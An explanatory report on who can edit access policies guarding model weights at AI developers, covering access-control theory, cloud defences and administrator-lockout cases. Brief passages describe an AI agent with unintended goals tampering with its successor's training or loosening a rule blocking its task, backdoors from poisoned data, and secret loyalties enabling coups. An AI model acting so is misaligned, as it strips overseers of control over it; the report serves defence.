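# Who may change the access rules at frontier AI developers

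## What is an access policy, and why does it matter who can change it?

An access policy is the set of rules, roles, group memberships and approval requirements that decide who may do what to which asset. A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, has an access policy for its models, its training data and the computers that hold them. Policies have to be updated as staff join, change jobs and leave, so every organisation gives some people or programs a permission-editing right. This is the right to change the access policy itself, as distinct from the right to use an asset, and a person or program that has it is an administrator. Even if a developer protects its strongest model with a strict rule, a single administrator may be able to change that rule.

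### What the policy protects

An AI developer's most valuable asset is usually its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. They are stored in large files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model.

Reading the weights means loading them into a computer's memory. The servers that answer customers' questions have to do this constantly, so no developer can forbid it outright, and researchers do it to study how a model works inside. If someone copies the weights to a machine outside the company, the developer can't monitor the copy, limit its use, shut it down or get it back. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on a chosen set of examples. An employee who is allowed to fine-tune a model can train away its refusals of dangerous requests, or train in a behaviour that nobody else knows about. Some employees may also have permission to run an unrestricted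 model, a version without those refusals or without the filters that screen customers' requests. They can use the model's full ability, in hacking for instance, although the weights never leave the company's machines.

Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, while tampering with them breaches integrity, which in computer security means freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that companies and governments have paid too little attention to integrity. Their most serious long-term concern is a model that secretly works for an attacker. They also describe a cruder attack, the model swap, in which someone trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the legitimate weights with its own. They recommend guarding against swaps with checksums, which are short codes that software computes from a file and that change whenever the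 file does.

An access policy cannot stop every attack of this sort. Much of the text models learn from comes from the public internet, where an outsider can plant poisoned documents without an account at the company. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The policy matters in the later stages of training, which mostly use private data, because an attacker generally needs inside access to tamper with that data.

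### How software decides a request

When a user signs in, the system identifies their account. Each request then consists of an account, an action and an asset. Software often called a policy engine checks the request against the policy and determines whether it is allowed, and the system that holds the asset enforces the result.

A separate rule for every employee would soon become unmanageable, so administrators put accounts into groups and give permissions to the group, or they define a role, a named set of permissions that goes with a job. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992), written at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, formally described role-based access control and contrasted it with discretionary access control, where a user who has access to a file may pass that access on to a colleague. In the paper's hospital example, a doctor may prescribe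 medicine but may not pass that power to a nurse, because the hospital, as the owner of the system, decides who prescribes.

Their description uses a few sets. For each subject *s* (a user, or a program that acts for one), AR(*s*) is the role that *s* is using now and RA(*s*) is the set of roles that *s* may take on. For each role *r*, TA(*r*) is the set of transactions open to that role, a transaction being an operation tied to particular data. If exec(*s*, *t*) means that subject *s* can execute transaction *t*, three rules follow:

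- exec(*s*, *t*) ⇒ AR(*s*) ≠ ∅. Nobody can do anything without an active role.
- AR(*s*) ⊆ RA(*s*). Nobody can use a role outside their own list.
- exec(*s*, *t*) ⇒ *t* ∈ TA(AR(*s*)). Nobody can execute a transaction that their active role does not include.

The right role is necessary for access but does not guarantee it, because an organisation can add further conditions. One is a two-person rule, under which two authorised people must approve an action before it happens. This is a form of separation of duty, which Ferraiolo and Kuhn discuss. The principle is that no single person should be able to carry out every step of a sensitive process, such as both initiating and authorising a payment. Under static separation of duty, anyone who can initiate payments can never authorise them. Under the dynamic form, one person can hold both roles but cannot authorise a payment that he or she initiated,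 so the system has to check the user's identity as well as the role. A two-person rule also needs an identity check, since the two approvals have to come from different people.

The three rules take the sets RA and TA as given. Ferraiolo and Kuhn assign the job of filling them in to a system administrator, who is supposed to follow the organisation's guidelines and not personal judgement, but the rules don't enforce this. If an administrator adds a name to RA without good reason, the software still applies all three rules correctly and lets that person in.

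### Seven people at a fictional developer

A fictional AI developer guards its strongest model with a two-person rule. Nineteen people affect access to the model's weights, and none of them holds more than one of the jobs below.

| Job | People | What each can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian | 12 | Give one of the two approvals that reading the weights requires |
| Identity administrator | 5 | Edit the policy that sets this requirement |
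| Organisation owner | 2 | Appoint administrators, themselves included |

Under the policy as written, no one can read the weights alone. A read needs approval from two of the 12 custodians, and any of the 66 possible pairs can give it. The identity administrators cannot approve anything.

An identity administrator can lower the approval threshold, the number of people who must agree before an action takes effect, from two to one, and add his or her own account to the custodian group. The administrator can then read the weights alone. An organisation owner can do the same after one more step, self-appointment as administrator, which needs no one else's approval. The two owners can therefore also edit permissions, which makes them administrators in the broad sense, whatever their job title. In total, seven of the 19 people can each undo the two-person rule and gain access to the weights without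 asking anyone.

As a rough illustration, suppose that a thief has a 1% chance of getting into any one account, independently of the others. The thief needs either two of the 12 custodian accounts or one of the seven accounts that can change the rule. The chance of getting into at least two custodian accounts is about 0.6%, and the chance of getting into at least one of the seven is about 6.8%, or eleven times as high. In practice, a developer probably protects its administrators' accounts more carefully, which would lower the second figure, and one successful phishing campaign might catch several custodians together, which would raise the first.

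### Changing a rule and using one

Two dishonest custodians could do great harm, but they would need to act together for each read, and both names would be in the record. A changed rule, by contrast, applies to every later request until somebody notices and changes it back, even if the administrator who made the edit has left the company.

A policy change also affects more people. Suppose an administrator adds a team of 200 engineers to the custodian group for one urgent job. All 200 can now approve reads of the weights, including those who never asked for the right and do not know they have it. An attacker could gain the same right by stealing any one of their accounts.

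A request that breaks a rule is refused, and security teams watch for refusals. If someone first edits the rule to permit the request, the log shows an ordinary read by an account with the proper role. The only sign of trouble is the edit, which may have been made months earlier among hundreds of routine changes. An administrator can also misuse the right to edit the policy by denying access to others, for example by emptying the custodian group so that colleagues can no longer get in. Such lockouts have been part of real takeovers.

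No developer can simply abolish the right to edit permissions. Ferraiolo and Kuhn observe that what a role allows changes slowly, and that the administrator's routine work is granting and revoking membership in roles as people arrive, change jobs and leave. If nobody could edit the policy, a custodian who resigned would still have a custodian's access. The developer can choose who holds the right and what must happen before an edit takes effect.

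### Who might misuse the right

The simplest case is a rogue administrator, an employee who was given the right to change access rules for legitimate work and misuses it. Banerjee and Aarne rate attacks on AI models by insiders as moderately likely. Insiders may have been recruited by a foreign intelligence service, or may be motivated by a political cause or a grievance, and they know where monitoring is weak. The threat of prosecution deters some of them, but Banerjee and Aarne note that, as far as they know, no court has tested the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against employees who subvert a model using access they were authorised to have.

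An intruder who steals an administrator's account can change the access policy without the administrator's cooperation. *AI Integrity* opens with an invented scenario in which Chinese intelligence operatives phish several engineers at a leading AI company, use their credentials to stay inside its systems, and then poison training data. With an administrator's credentials, they could have edited the access policy. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. The policy engine cannot distinguish the thief from the account's owner because it checks only the account. Requiring a second approver helps, provided that the thief has not stolen that person's account too.

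AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own with tools and accounts, can also be administrators. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned with an agent that comes out of training with goals its developers did not intend. Such an agent might tamper with its successor's training, and it would have ample opportunity because many developers aim to automate AI research. An agent without such goals could also do damage by loosening a rule that blocked its task. Two-person rules work poorly for agents because, if two copies of the same model give the approvals, a flaw in the model is likely to affect both.

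A chief executive who cannot edit permissions in the software may still be able to instruct someone who can. Banerjee and Aarne argue that constraints are weakest at this level, because senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review. They cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions scandal as precedents. These frauds are evidence that senior people can get past internal checks, but only indirect evidence about access rules. Such orders are also harder to guard against because deciding policy is part of a leader's job, so an administrator may not be able to tell whether an order is improper.

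### Insiders and the seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the most alarming argument for care over these rights. It points out that even dictators have always depended on soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to turn up, and that the possibility of refusal spreads power through a society. AI systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence could do much of this work instead. A head of state or the head of an AI project could then replace staff with systems loyal to one person. Someone working at a developer could build a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to the models it helps create. A few executives or officials could also keep the strongest capabilities to themselves, citing security or productivity.

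The access policy directly affects the last two dangers. An insider needs permission to alter the weights or the training data to plant a secret loyalty. Keeping a capability exclusive requires a policy that shuts everyone else out, which an administrator can write.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern the models they use internally, similarly argues that a traditional coup requires many conspirators, but a small group with highly advanced AI could stage one without them. The primer also describes how power could shift to a company unintentionally if governments come to depend on its AI for critical strategic operations. A footnote adds that a deliberate coup could also become possible if insiders or third parties stole the system.

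A serious objection is that almost everyone would lose if a tiny group took power, including present elites and the staff of rival AI companies, so many people would have the motive and the means to prevent it. Zershaaneh Qureshi put a version of this to Hadshar in an interview for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, asking whether checks and balances would prevent such a takeover and whether the argument rests on extreme assumptions about how fast AI will improve. Hadshar answered that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that AI could take over the jobs of the journalists, judges and civil servants who now keep power from concentrating.

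How well this answers the objection depends on how one expects AI to develop. If AI improves gradually and several developers remain about equally advanced, institutions have time to respond and each developer has rivals able to resist it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the risk is greatest if one project has far more powerful systems than its competitors, or if armies deploy fully autonomous ones. The more modest worry is that someone quietly edits a rule and then steals or tampers with a model, which could happen without either condition.

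Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. But they argue that a leader cannot remove some safeguards, such as government oversight, alone, and that others will be harder to remove if their advocates have argued for them convincingly and built them efficiently. They add that leaders may only consider seizing power if they see a clear opportunity. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also warns that people in authority may remove safeguards they find inconvenient.

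## Why can the right to edit permissions amount to every permission?

People who can give a permission to others can usually give it to themselves. When an administrator adds an account to a group, the software checks that the administrator may edit the group, but it doesn't usually check whether the account is the administrator's own. Some of the earliest formal work on access control includes this ability. The first example in *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) is a simple file-sharing scheme in which the owner of a file may give anyone, including themselves, the right to read, write or execute it.

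To know how many people can read a model's weights, a developer has to count those who could give themselves access as well as those who already have it.

### Counting by repeated expansion

The count starts from the access and works backwards. We assume that only an existing organisation owner at the fictional developer can appoint another.

| Round | Question | People added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
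| 0 | Who can read the weights alone? | Nobody, because a read needs two custodians | 0 |
| 1 | Who can edit that requirement alone? | Five identity administrators | 5 |
| 2 | Who can appoint an identity administrator alone? | Two organisation owners | 7 |
| 3 | Who can appoint an organisation owner alone? | Nobody new, because only owners can | 7 |

The number of people who can act alone rises from the declared zero to the same seven as before. None of them is a custodian, so if the developer ran background checks only on custodians, it would miss all seven.

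The same procedure works for any asset. Let T₀ contain only the power to read the weights without help. Let Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ plus every power whose holder can use it, without help, to obtain a power already in Tₖ. The procedure stops when a round adds no new power, which always happens if the list of powers is finite. At the fictional developer, the final set contains the powers to read the weights without help, edit the policy and make appointments, so the count includes anyone who holds at least one of these.

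The count will be too low if the list of powers is incomplete. For example, a real company would have to include the power to reset an administrator's password and the accounts that automated systems use to change permissions.

The expansion is easy here because nobody loses one power by gaining another, and nobody needs to create new accounts or roles. Larger systems often have roles that exclude each other, rules that remove rights, and commands that create accounts. In those systems, the order of the steps matters, and the number of accounts may grow without limit.

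### What Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether an algorithm could answer this kind of question for every system. They describe a system's permissions as an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Subjects count as objects too. The cell in row *s* and column *o* lists the rights that *s* has over *o*.

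A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out one or more of six basic operations: entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. In one example, a user named Sam creates a file, which makes him its owner, and then gives Joe the right to read it by entering that right in Joe's row.

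A command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell that did not contain it. A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands leads to a leak of that right, and otherwise it is safe. This sense of "safe" is unrelated to AI safety. Leaks are not always bad, since people use computers to share things. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted people from the table before applying the test, because an owner can always hand out rights and the test means little while such people remain. At the fictional developer, the weights pass the test once all seven people who can change the rules are removed from the table. The developer is therefore relying on those seven to be honest and to keep their accounts secure.

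The main theorem is that the safety problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every set of commands, starting table and right, whether the table is safe for that right.

The proof uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite set of internal states and an endless tape of cells, each of which holds one symbol. At each step the machine reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right, and may change state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach a chosen final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build an access matrix that imitates any such machine:

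1. Each tape cell that the machine has visited becomes a subject. Every subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. If a cell holds the symbol X, its subject has a right called X over itself. If the machine is in state *q* and is reading that cell, the subject also has a right called *q* over itself.
3. Each of the machine's rules becomes a command, or two commands if the machine moves right, because it may need a new cell. Suppose the rule for state *q* and symbol X is to write Y, change to state *p* and move left. The command checks that subject *s* owns subject *s′*, and that *s′* has *q* and X over itself. It then replaces X with Y, deletes *q*, and gives *s* the right *p* over itself.
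4. At most one command can apply at any time, so the table follows the machine step by step. The right named after the final state enters the table only if the machine reaches that state.

An algorithm that could always decide safety could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. Tripunitara and Li (2006) noticed in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that the construction fails for a machine that starts in its final state, because no command runs and nothing leaks. This is easy to fix by checking for that case first.

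Despite the theorem, it may still be possible to prove that a particular company's policy is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the theorem to a result about formal grammars. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people can still prove that the grammar of a given programming language is not. The theorem's proof also depends on a system arranged to work like a Turing machine. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) cites the textbook author Bishop's observation that this construction was deliberately artificial and its assumptions impractical for real systems.

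### Systems that an algorithm can check

A real company has a limited number of accounts and files, so its safety problem is decidable, though it may still be very hard. Harrison and colleagues proved that, without commands that create subjects or objects, the problem is PSPACE-complete. That puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every case. Forbidding deletion but allowing creation leaves the problem undecidable, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides based partly on a 1978 paper by Harrison and Ruzzo.

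Harrison and colleagues also found an easier class, in which every command carries out just one basic operation. If a leak is possible in such a system, a fairly short sequence of commands can produce it, so an algorithm needs to search only up to a known length. For a fixed set of commands, the search time grows polynomially with the size of the table. If the commands are part of the input, the problem is NP-complete, so a proposed leak is quick to verify, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case.

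Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in this proof too. The original argument left out deletions, but under the formal definition it counts as a leak when a user loses a right and then regains it, which cannot happen without a deletion. They repaired the proof, and the result stands. They also argue that Harrison and colleagues probably meant to ask whether a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start, which is closer to what a security team wants to know.

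This class leaves out most ordinary systems, because even creating a file takes two operations, one to make the file and one to record its owner. Harrison and colleagues call systems in this class "not terribly realistic". Researchers still use similar restrictions. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025), for example, relies on a comparable assumption for its main result about a newer framework, Next Generation Access Control.

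Some systems are more useful and still easy to check. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, recounts that in 1976 Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. *The Design and Demonstration of an Actor-Based, Application-Aware Access Control Evaluation Framework* (Garrison, Lee and Hinrichs, 2013) concludes from these results that the most capable access-control system is not always the right choice. A developer that keeps its rules for granting access simple gives up some flexibility, but it can work out who could end up with the weights.

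When a complete check is impossible, a program can still search for a sequence of commands that leaks the right, as *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes. If the program finds one, the system is unsafe, but if it finds none, a longer search might still find one. Solver-based tools, covered in a later section, can settle narrower questions about a policy.

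### Limiting what administrators can grant

Organisations can also restrict permission-editing rights to spread administrative work without giving every local administrator full control. This was the aim of Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer (1999) in *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles*, which notes that a large company may have thousands of roles and hundreds of thousands of users, too many for a small central team to manage.

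The ARBAC97 model separates administrative roles from ordinary ones. A rule of the form can_assign(*x*, *y*, {*a*, *b*, *c*}) means that a member of administrative role *x* can put a user into role *a*, *b* or *c* if the user already meets condition *y*. In the published example, Alice is the security officer for one engineering project. She can add Bob to the project's three ordinary roles because he already belongs to the engineering department, but she cannot make him project lead. She cannot add Charlie to any of these roles because he is not in the department.

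The condition restricts whom Alice can add, but if she belongs to the engineering department, she can add her own account unless a separate constraint forbids it.

The fictional developer could use such a rule to let identity administrators appoint custodians only from a list of vetted researchers, so an administrator not on the list could not become a custodian. This would work only if the administrators could no longer edit the list, the approval threshold or the rule itself. If the developer gave those rights only to the two owners, the number of people able to act alone would fall from seven to two.

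Sandhu and colleagues considered adding a second level of administrative roles to manage the first, then a third, and so on, but decided that this was unnecessary. In their model, a chief security officer controls the administrative roles. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes two ways to arrange the right to change permissions. Under hierarchical control, another authorisation governs who can change each authorisation, which produces a tree. Under self control, each authorisation specifies who may change it. People can grant themselves access under both, since whoever controls the top of the tree can work down to any asset, and anyone whom an authorisation names as its editor can usually add their own account to it.

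In 2003 Crampton and Loizou, in *Administrative Scope*, criticised ARBAC97 because it treats the set of administrative roles as fixed and doesn't cover the appointment of administrators. Their alternative derives each administrator's authority from the role hierarchy, in which senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones. The administrative scope of a role *r* is

S(*r*) = {*s* ∈ R : *s* ≤ *r* and ↑*s* \ ↑*r* ⊆ ↓*r*}.

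Here R is the set of all roles, and *s* ≤ *r* means that *s* is junior to *r* or the same role. The set ↑*s* contains *s* and everything senior to it, and ↓*r* contains *r* and everything junior to it. A role *s* is within the scope of *r* if every path upwards from *s* passes through *r*. A project lead's scope therefore includes the engineers on that project but not the department-wide role that all engineers share, because changing that role would also affect other projects. An administrator can give another role control over part of the hierarchy only if that role and that part both lie within the administrator's own scope.

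Crampton and Loizou tested ARBAC97 and their own model on thirteen changes to an example role hierarchy. ARBAC97 allowed two of the changes and theirs allowed eleven. They chose the changes themselves, and a more permissive model isn't necessarily more secure, but the comparison suggests that ARBAC97 is too rigid for everyday use. Their model doesn't prevent users from granting themselves permissions either. In one example, a user named Anne controls a set of roles she doesn't hold, and they note that she can assign herself to any of them.

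These models can also be difficult to check. Crampton and Loizou report two independent proofs that the safety problem is undecidable for RBAC96, the general role-based model on which ARBAC97 builds. For ARBAC-style administrative rules, researchers usually ask whether a set of administrators could, through some series of changes, put a given user into a given role. *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies* (2010) calls this the user-role reachability problem and works backwards from the goal, much as the expansion does. According to *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy* (2021), Jha and colleagues classed such problems as PSPACE-complete without restrictions, and as NP-complete or solvable in polynomial time for restricted kinds of policy. A person can do the analysis by hand for a developer with 19 relevant people and three jobs, but analysing thousands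 of mutually exclusive roles may require restricting the rules that administrators can write.

### Defences in cloud systems

Cloud providers offer several defences against people granting themselves permissions. Someone controls the setting for each defence, so the developer has to include that person in the expansion.

A permission boundary is an upper limit on what an account can do, whatever anyone grants it. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, offers such boundaries for individual users and roles. An account's policy can give it only the permissions that the boundary also allows. The owners of the fictional developer could give each identity administrator a boundary that leaves out reading the weights, so that an administrator who joined the custodian group still couldn't read them. The boundary would also have to stop administrators from lowering the approval threshold and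 from creating accounts without the same limit. Anyone who can edit or remove the boundaries can lift these limits, so if only the two owners can do that, the count falls to two.

An organisation-wide deny rule refuses a kind of request across many accounts, even if someone lower down has granted permission for it. Amazon calls its version service control policies, and Google Cloud has deny policies that an administrator can attach to a whole organisation. A developer could refuse every read of the weights except through the system that collects the custodians' approvals. Identity administrators could then edit the custodian group without opening another route to the weights, although whoever runs the approval system would have to be counted among the people who could get access. Anyone who may edit policy at the organisation's top level can lift the rule. Amazon's service control policies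 also have no effect on the organisation's management account, so the developer should keep both the weights and everyday work out of that account.

Another option is to separate those who grant access from those who use it. Developers can encrypt the weights, so that reading them takes both the file and a decryption key, and put different administrators in charge of each. An administrator who granted themselves access to the file would then see only scrambled data. Amazon's key management service distinguishes key administrators, who manage a key, from key users, who decrypt with it. Under the standard arrangement, however, a key administrator can edit the key's policy and become a key user, so the separation within the key service is weak. The separation between the file's administrators and the key's is stronger, since neither group could read the weights without the other. Anyone with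 authority over both groups can undo it, which at the fictional developer means either owner.

Time limits reduce how long people hold the right to edit permissions. With Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, a person can be eligible for an administrator role without holding it. To use the role, they activate it for a limited period, and their company can require a stated reason, a further identity check or another person's approval. Google offers a similar service. Someone who steals an eligible administrator's password may get no special rights until they pass those checks.

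If activation needs no second person, time limits don't change the count, because all seven people can still activate their roles and act alone. Any rule change made during an activation outlasts it. The people who manage the activation settings can relax them or assign a role permanently. Microsoft also advises customers to keep two emergency accounts that permanently hold the highest role, in case nobody can sign in the normal way.

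Even if the fictional developer adopted all four defences, either owner could still remove them. To ensure that nobody could act alone, the developer would have to require the owners to approve each other's changes.

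## What has happened when administrators took over the systems they ran?

Court records and first-hand accounts document several disputes in which administrators shut their employers out of computer systems, or organisations shut out administrators who believed the systems were theirs to run. None of the cases below happened at a frontier AI developer, but in each a few people could decide who else had access, much as the identity administrators and owners can at the fictional developer.

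### San Francisco's city network

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer in the department that ran San Francisco's computer network. From 2005 he set up a new fibre-optic network, FiberWAN, which came to serve more than 65 city departments. This account of his case relies mainly on *P. v. Childs* (2013), the California Court of Appeal ruling that upheld his criminal conviction.

At first Childs shared the administrator password with his assistant, Glacier Ybanez. When Ybanez returned from another assignment in spring 2007, the password no longer worked and the backup copies of the network's settings were gone from a server other engineers could use. Childs refused to give him the new password. Nobody had to approve the change, and from then on only Childs could administer the network.

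Their manager, Herbert Tong, found out in May 2007, when a department had trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away. Tong saw that the network now depended on one person, but he wanted the project finished and feared that Childs would work less if challenged. Before one long absence, Childs gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong later returned it unopened to prove that he had not used them. In February 2008, Tong ordered Childs to share access, and Childs refused.

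Childs angrily confronted a security manager who was making an inventory of equipment. Then, on 9 July 2008, his superiors told him they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He denied having access, then gave them passwords that did not work. The city put him on leave, and police arrested him on 12 July. On 21 July, through his lawyer, he gave the correct passwords and the backups to the mayor, Gavin Newsom.

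For those 12 days the network kept running, but the city could not repair it, change it or remove Childs as its administrator. Childs had also set up the main devices so that a power cut would erase their settings, and the city had to postpone electrical maintenance at its data centre. The city paid consultants $646,000 to evaluate the network and spent $220,000 worth of staff time regaining access.

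Childs testified that he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security. His lawyers argued that nobody else in the department was competent to run it, that he had done no harm because service continued, and that this was an employment dispute. Some evidence supported parts of his case. A defence expert testified that managers do not normally need administrator access, and three experts said it was unwise to give passwords over a speakerphone, as the city had asked him to. CIO's *Sorting out the facts in the Terry Childs case* reported that the district attorney's office had put network passwords into public court records. The city then changed them, which cut off its remote-access service until users updated their settings.

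The prosecution pointed out that Childs had not mentioned security when he refused to give up the passwords. He had also filed the network's confidential design with a copyright application, which left it open to public inspection. The jury convicted him, and the trial court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,485,791. On appeal he argued that the California statute was aimed at hackers, not employees with authorised access. The appeal court disagreed. Several offences in the statute require unauthorised access, but the one he faced, disrupting or denying computer services, does not. An employer in California may therefore have a criminal remedy against an authorised administrator, even though Banerjee and Aarne found the equivalent federal question untested for AI models.

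### A ransom demand in New Jersey

Daniel Rhyne was an infrastructure engineer at an industrial company in New Jersey. On the afternoon of 25 November 2023, the company's network administrators began receiving password reset notices and discovered that their administrator accounts no longer existed. Forty-four minutes later, someone emailed a demand for 20 bitcoin, then worth about $750,000, and threatened to shut down 40 servers a day for ten days.

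The changes came from one legitimate administrator account. *United States of America v. Daniel Rhyne* (Lee, 2024), an FBI agent's sworn complaint, describes Rhyne's use of that account as unauthorised and says that someone using his laptop had opened a company spreadsheet containing its password two weeks earlier. *Il verrouille plus de 3 000 PC de son entreprise*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports instead that he already had the rights he needed. Whichever is correct, whoever used the account needed no one's approval to delete 13 other administrator accounts and change the passwords of 301 users. They could also use it to change passwords that controlled 254 servers and 3,284 workstations.

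Rhyne set up these changes shortly after eight in the morning and timed them for four in the afternoon, so the company had nearly eight hours to notice and cancel them. Investigators later traced him through login records, building entry logs, security cameras and his home internet connection. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 to extortion and intentional damage to a computer (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty to Crimes*, 2026). He was sentenced to 32 months in prison (Townsend, *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison*, 2026).

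How much damage he did is less clear. Clubic reports that some of the threatened shutdowns took place, but Lee says only that they were planned for 3 December onwards. The complaint and the prosecutors' statements give no date for the company's full recovery.

### RubyGems and Bundler

RubyGems and Bundler are tools that programmers use to install shared packages of code written in the Ruby language. Ruby Central, a non-profit, runs RubyGems.org, the site that distributes the packages. Volunteers and part-time contractors, known as maintainers, looked after the code on GitHub, a service for storing and editing code.

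The most detailed account is *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026). Richard Schneeman, who writes as schneems, based it on interviews and GitHub's logs. He joined Ruby Central's open-source committee a few weeks after the events and belongs to one side of the dispute, though he also lists Ruby Central's mistakes.

In early September 2025, five people held the highest administrative rights on GitHub: Colby Swandale, Hiroshi Shibata, André Arko, Samuel Giddins and Martin Emde. Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, did not. In February, Arko had removed the last person who held these rights on Ruby Central's behalf. Ruby Central wanted to end Arko's and Giddins's access to its live systems because Giddins had resigned and Arko had given up his advisory role, although Arko still did paid on-call work. The two had also launched a new Ruby tool. Access to the live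 systems was tied to GitHub rights, and Ruby Central had no written procedure for removing anyone.

At Haught's request, Shibata removed Arko, Giddins and Emde from the highest access level on 10 September and added Haught. Shibata needed no one else's approval to do this. Swandale and another contractor, David Rodríguez, had told Haught that they did not support pushing Arko out of the open-source project without his consent. On 14 September, Arko said he would get someone to restore his rights whether or not Ruby Central agreed. Two days later, Shibata restored all three at Ruby Central's request.

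The board met on 18 September and decided to remove Arko's and Giddins's access to the live systems and their right to change the code. Haught carried this out the same day, but he also removed Emde and Rodríguez, who were not leaving. Ruby Central had meant to reduce Emde's rights, because it feared that other people might restore the departing pair's, and to return Rodríguez to the level he had before 10 September. Neither Haught nor Schneeman knew that removing someone at GitHub's highest level also removes them from every project underneath. The only way to undo this is to send new invitations. Haught apologised within an hour, but that evening Shibata cancelled an invitation that Swandale had sent to Emde 14 minutes earlier.

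Other administrators then took rights from 15 developers. Fourteen had last contributed in 2022 or earlier, or had never contributed. The other, Ellen Dash, had been active that year. Nobody sent any of them an explanation.

Ruby Central said it had a duty to protect the software supply chain. Its *Strengthening the Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* (2025) said it was acting on legal advice and a recent security audit, and would hold administrative access "temporarily" while it wrote new policies. In *We want to move Ruby forward*, Arko (2025) replied that the changes broke established project policies and that Ruby Central had reversed none of them after more than six weeks. In *Ruby on Rails in danger?*, Dash, writing as duckinator (2025), said that a maintainer had removed every other maintainer without warning on 9 September. Logs published by schneems contradict part of this account.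 They show that the maintainer, Shibata, removed three people from the highest access level. He also announced the change in a group chat.

The two sides also disagree about Arko's motives. schneems reports that on 17 September Arko offered to leave quietly in return for a licence to use and resell the site's download logs. Arko (2025) says that his proposal covered only information about companies and that he had no interest in personal data.

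The core team that develops the Ruby language, led by the language's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, took over both projects (LWN, 2025), and the maintainers did not regain control. In 2026 Ruby Central's board admitted that it had decided quickly and had not engaged the maintainers as it should have.

Ruby Central had meanwhile failed to remove all of Arko's access. It told him on 18 September that it had ended his access to the live systems. On 30 September he emailed to say he still had it, according to Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* (2025). Minutes later a blogger published screenshots showing access to the site's root account, which has every permission in a cloud system. Arko says that in the same email he reported still owning two of Ruby Central's GitHub organisations and asked what it wanted him to do. He says Ruby Central took more than three days to reply.

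Arko (2026) notes in *Towards an Amicable Resolution with Ruby Central* that three audits found no evidence of compromised data, accounts or packages. But Ruby Central's board described one review as inconclusive because key logs were no longer available. The missing logs make the lack of evidence less reassuring.

### The cases compared

| | Childs | Rhyne | Ruby Central's removals | Arko's remaining access |
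|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights held | Only administrator password | Administrator account for the whole network | Highest rights on GitHub | Root account of the live systems |
| Approval needed | None | None | None in the software; the board approved the second removal | None, as nobody had closed the account |
| How others noticed | Assistant's password stopped working | Password-reset notices | Chat message and lost access | Arko's email |
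| Duration | Over a year of sole control; 12-day lockout | Not stated in court papers | Six days, then no reversal after six weeks | At least 12 days after the removal notice |
| How it ended | Childs gave the passwords to the mayor | Recovery not described; prison sentence in 2026 | Ruby's core team took over the projects | Ruby Central opened an incident response |
| Response of the accused | He was protecting the network | Guilty plea | It had a duty to secure the service | He reported the access and did no harm |

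### Stopping a lone employee

Childs and Rhyne acted against their employers' wishes. If the software had required a second administrator to approve the removal of any administrator, either man would have needed an accomplice or a second administrator account. But a company that reviews only changes that give people more access would miss an administrator deleting a colleague's account.

The approval threshold must also allow changes when one owner refuses to cooperate. If the fictional developer required both of its owners to approve every change to administrators' rights, neither could take over alone, but either could block every change, including their own removal. With three owners and a threshold of two, two owners could still make changes if the third refused.

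An emergency account that ordinary administrators cannot alter would have shortened both lockouts. San Francisco may have had something close to such an account in Tong's envelope, but nobody tested the passwords, and Childs changed the password again on the morning of 9 July. A company that keeps one has to check regularly that it works.

An alert that one account was about to delete 13 others could also have given Rhyne's company eight hours to respond before his changes took effect. Better alerts would have made little difference in Childs's case, because Tong knew about the problem for more than a year and chose to wait. That choice is understandable when the person concerned is also the one who knows how to run the system.

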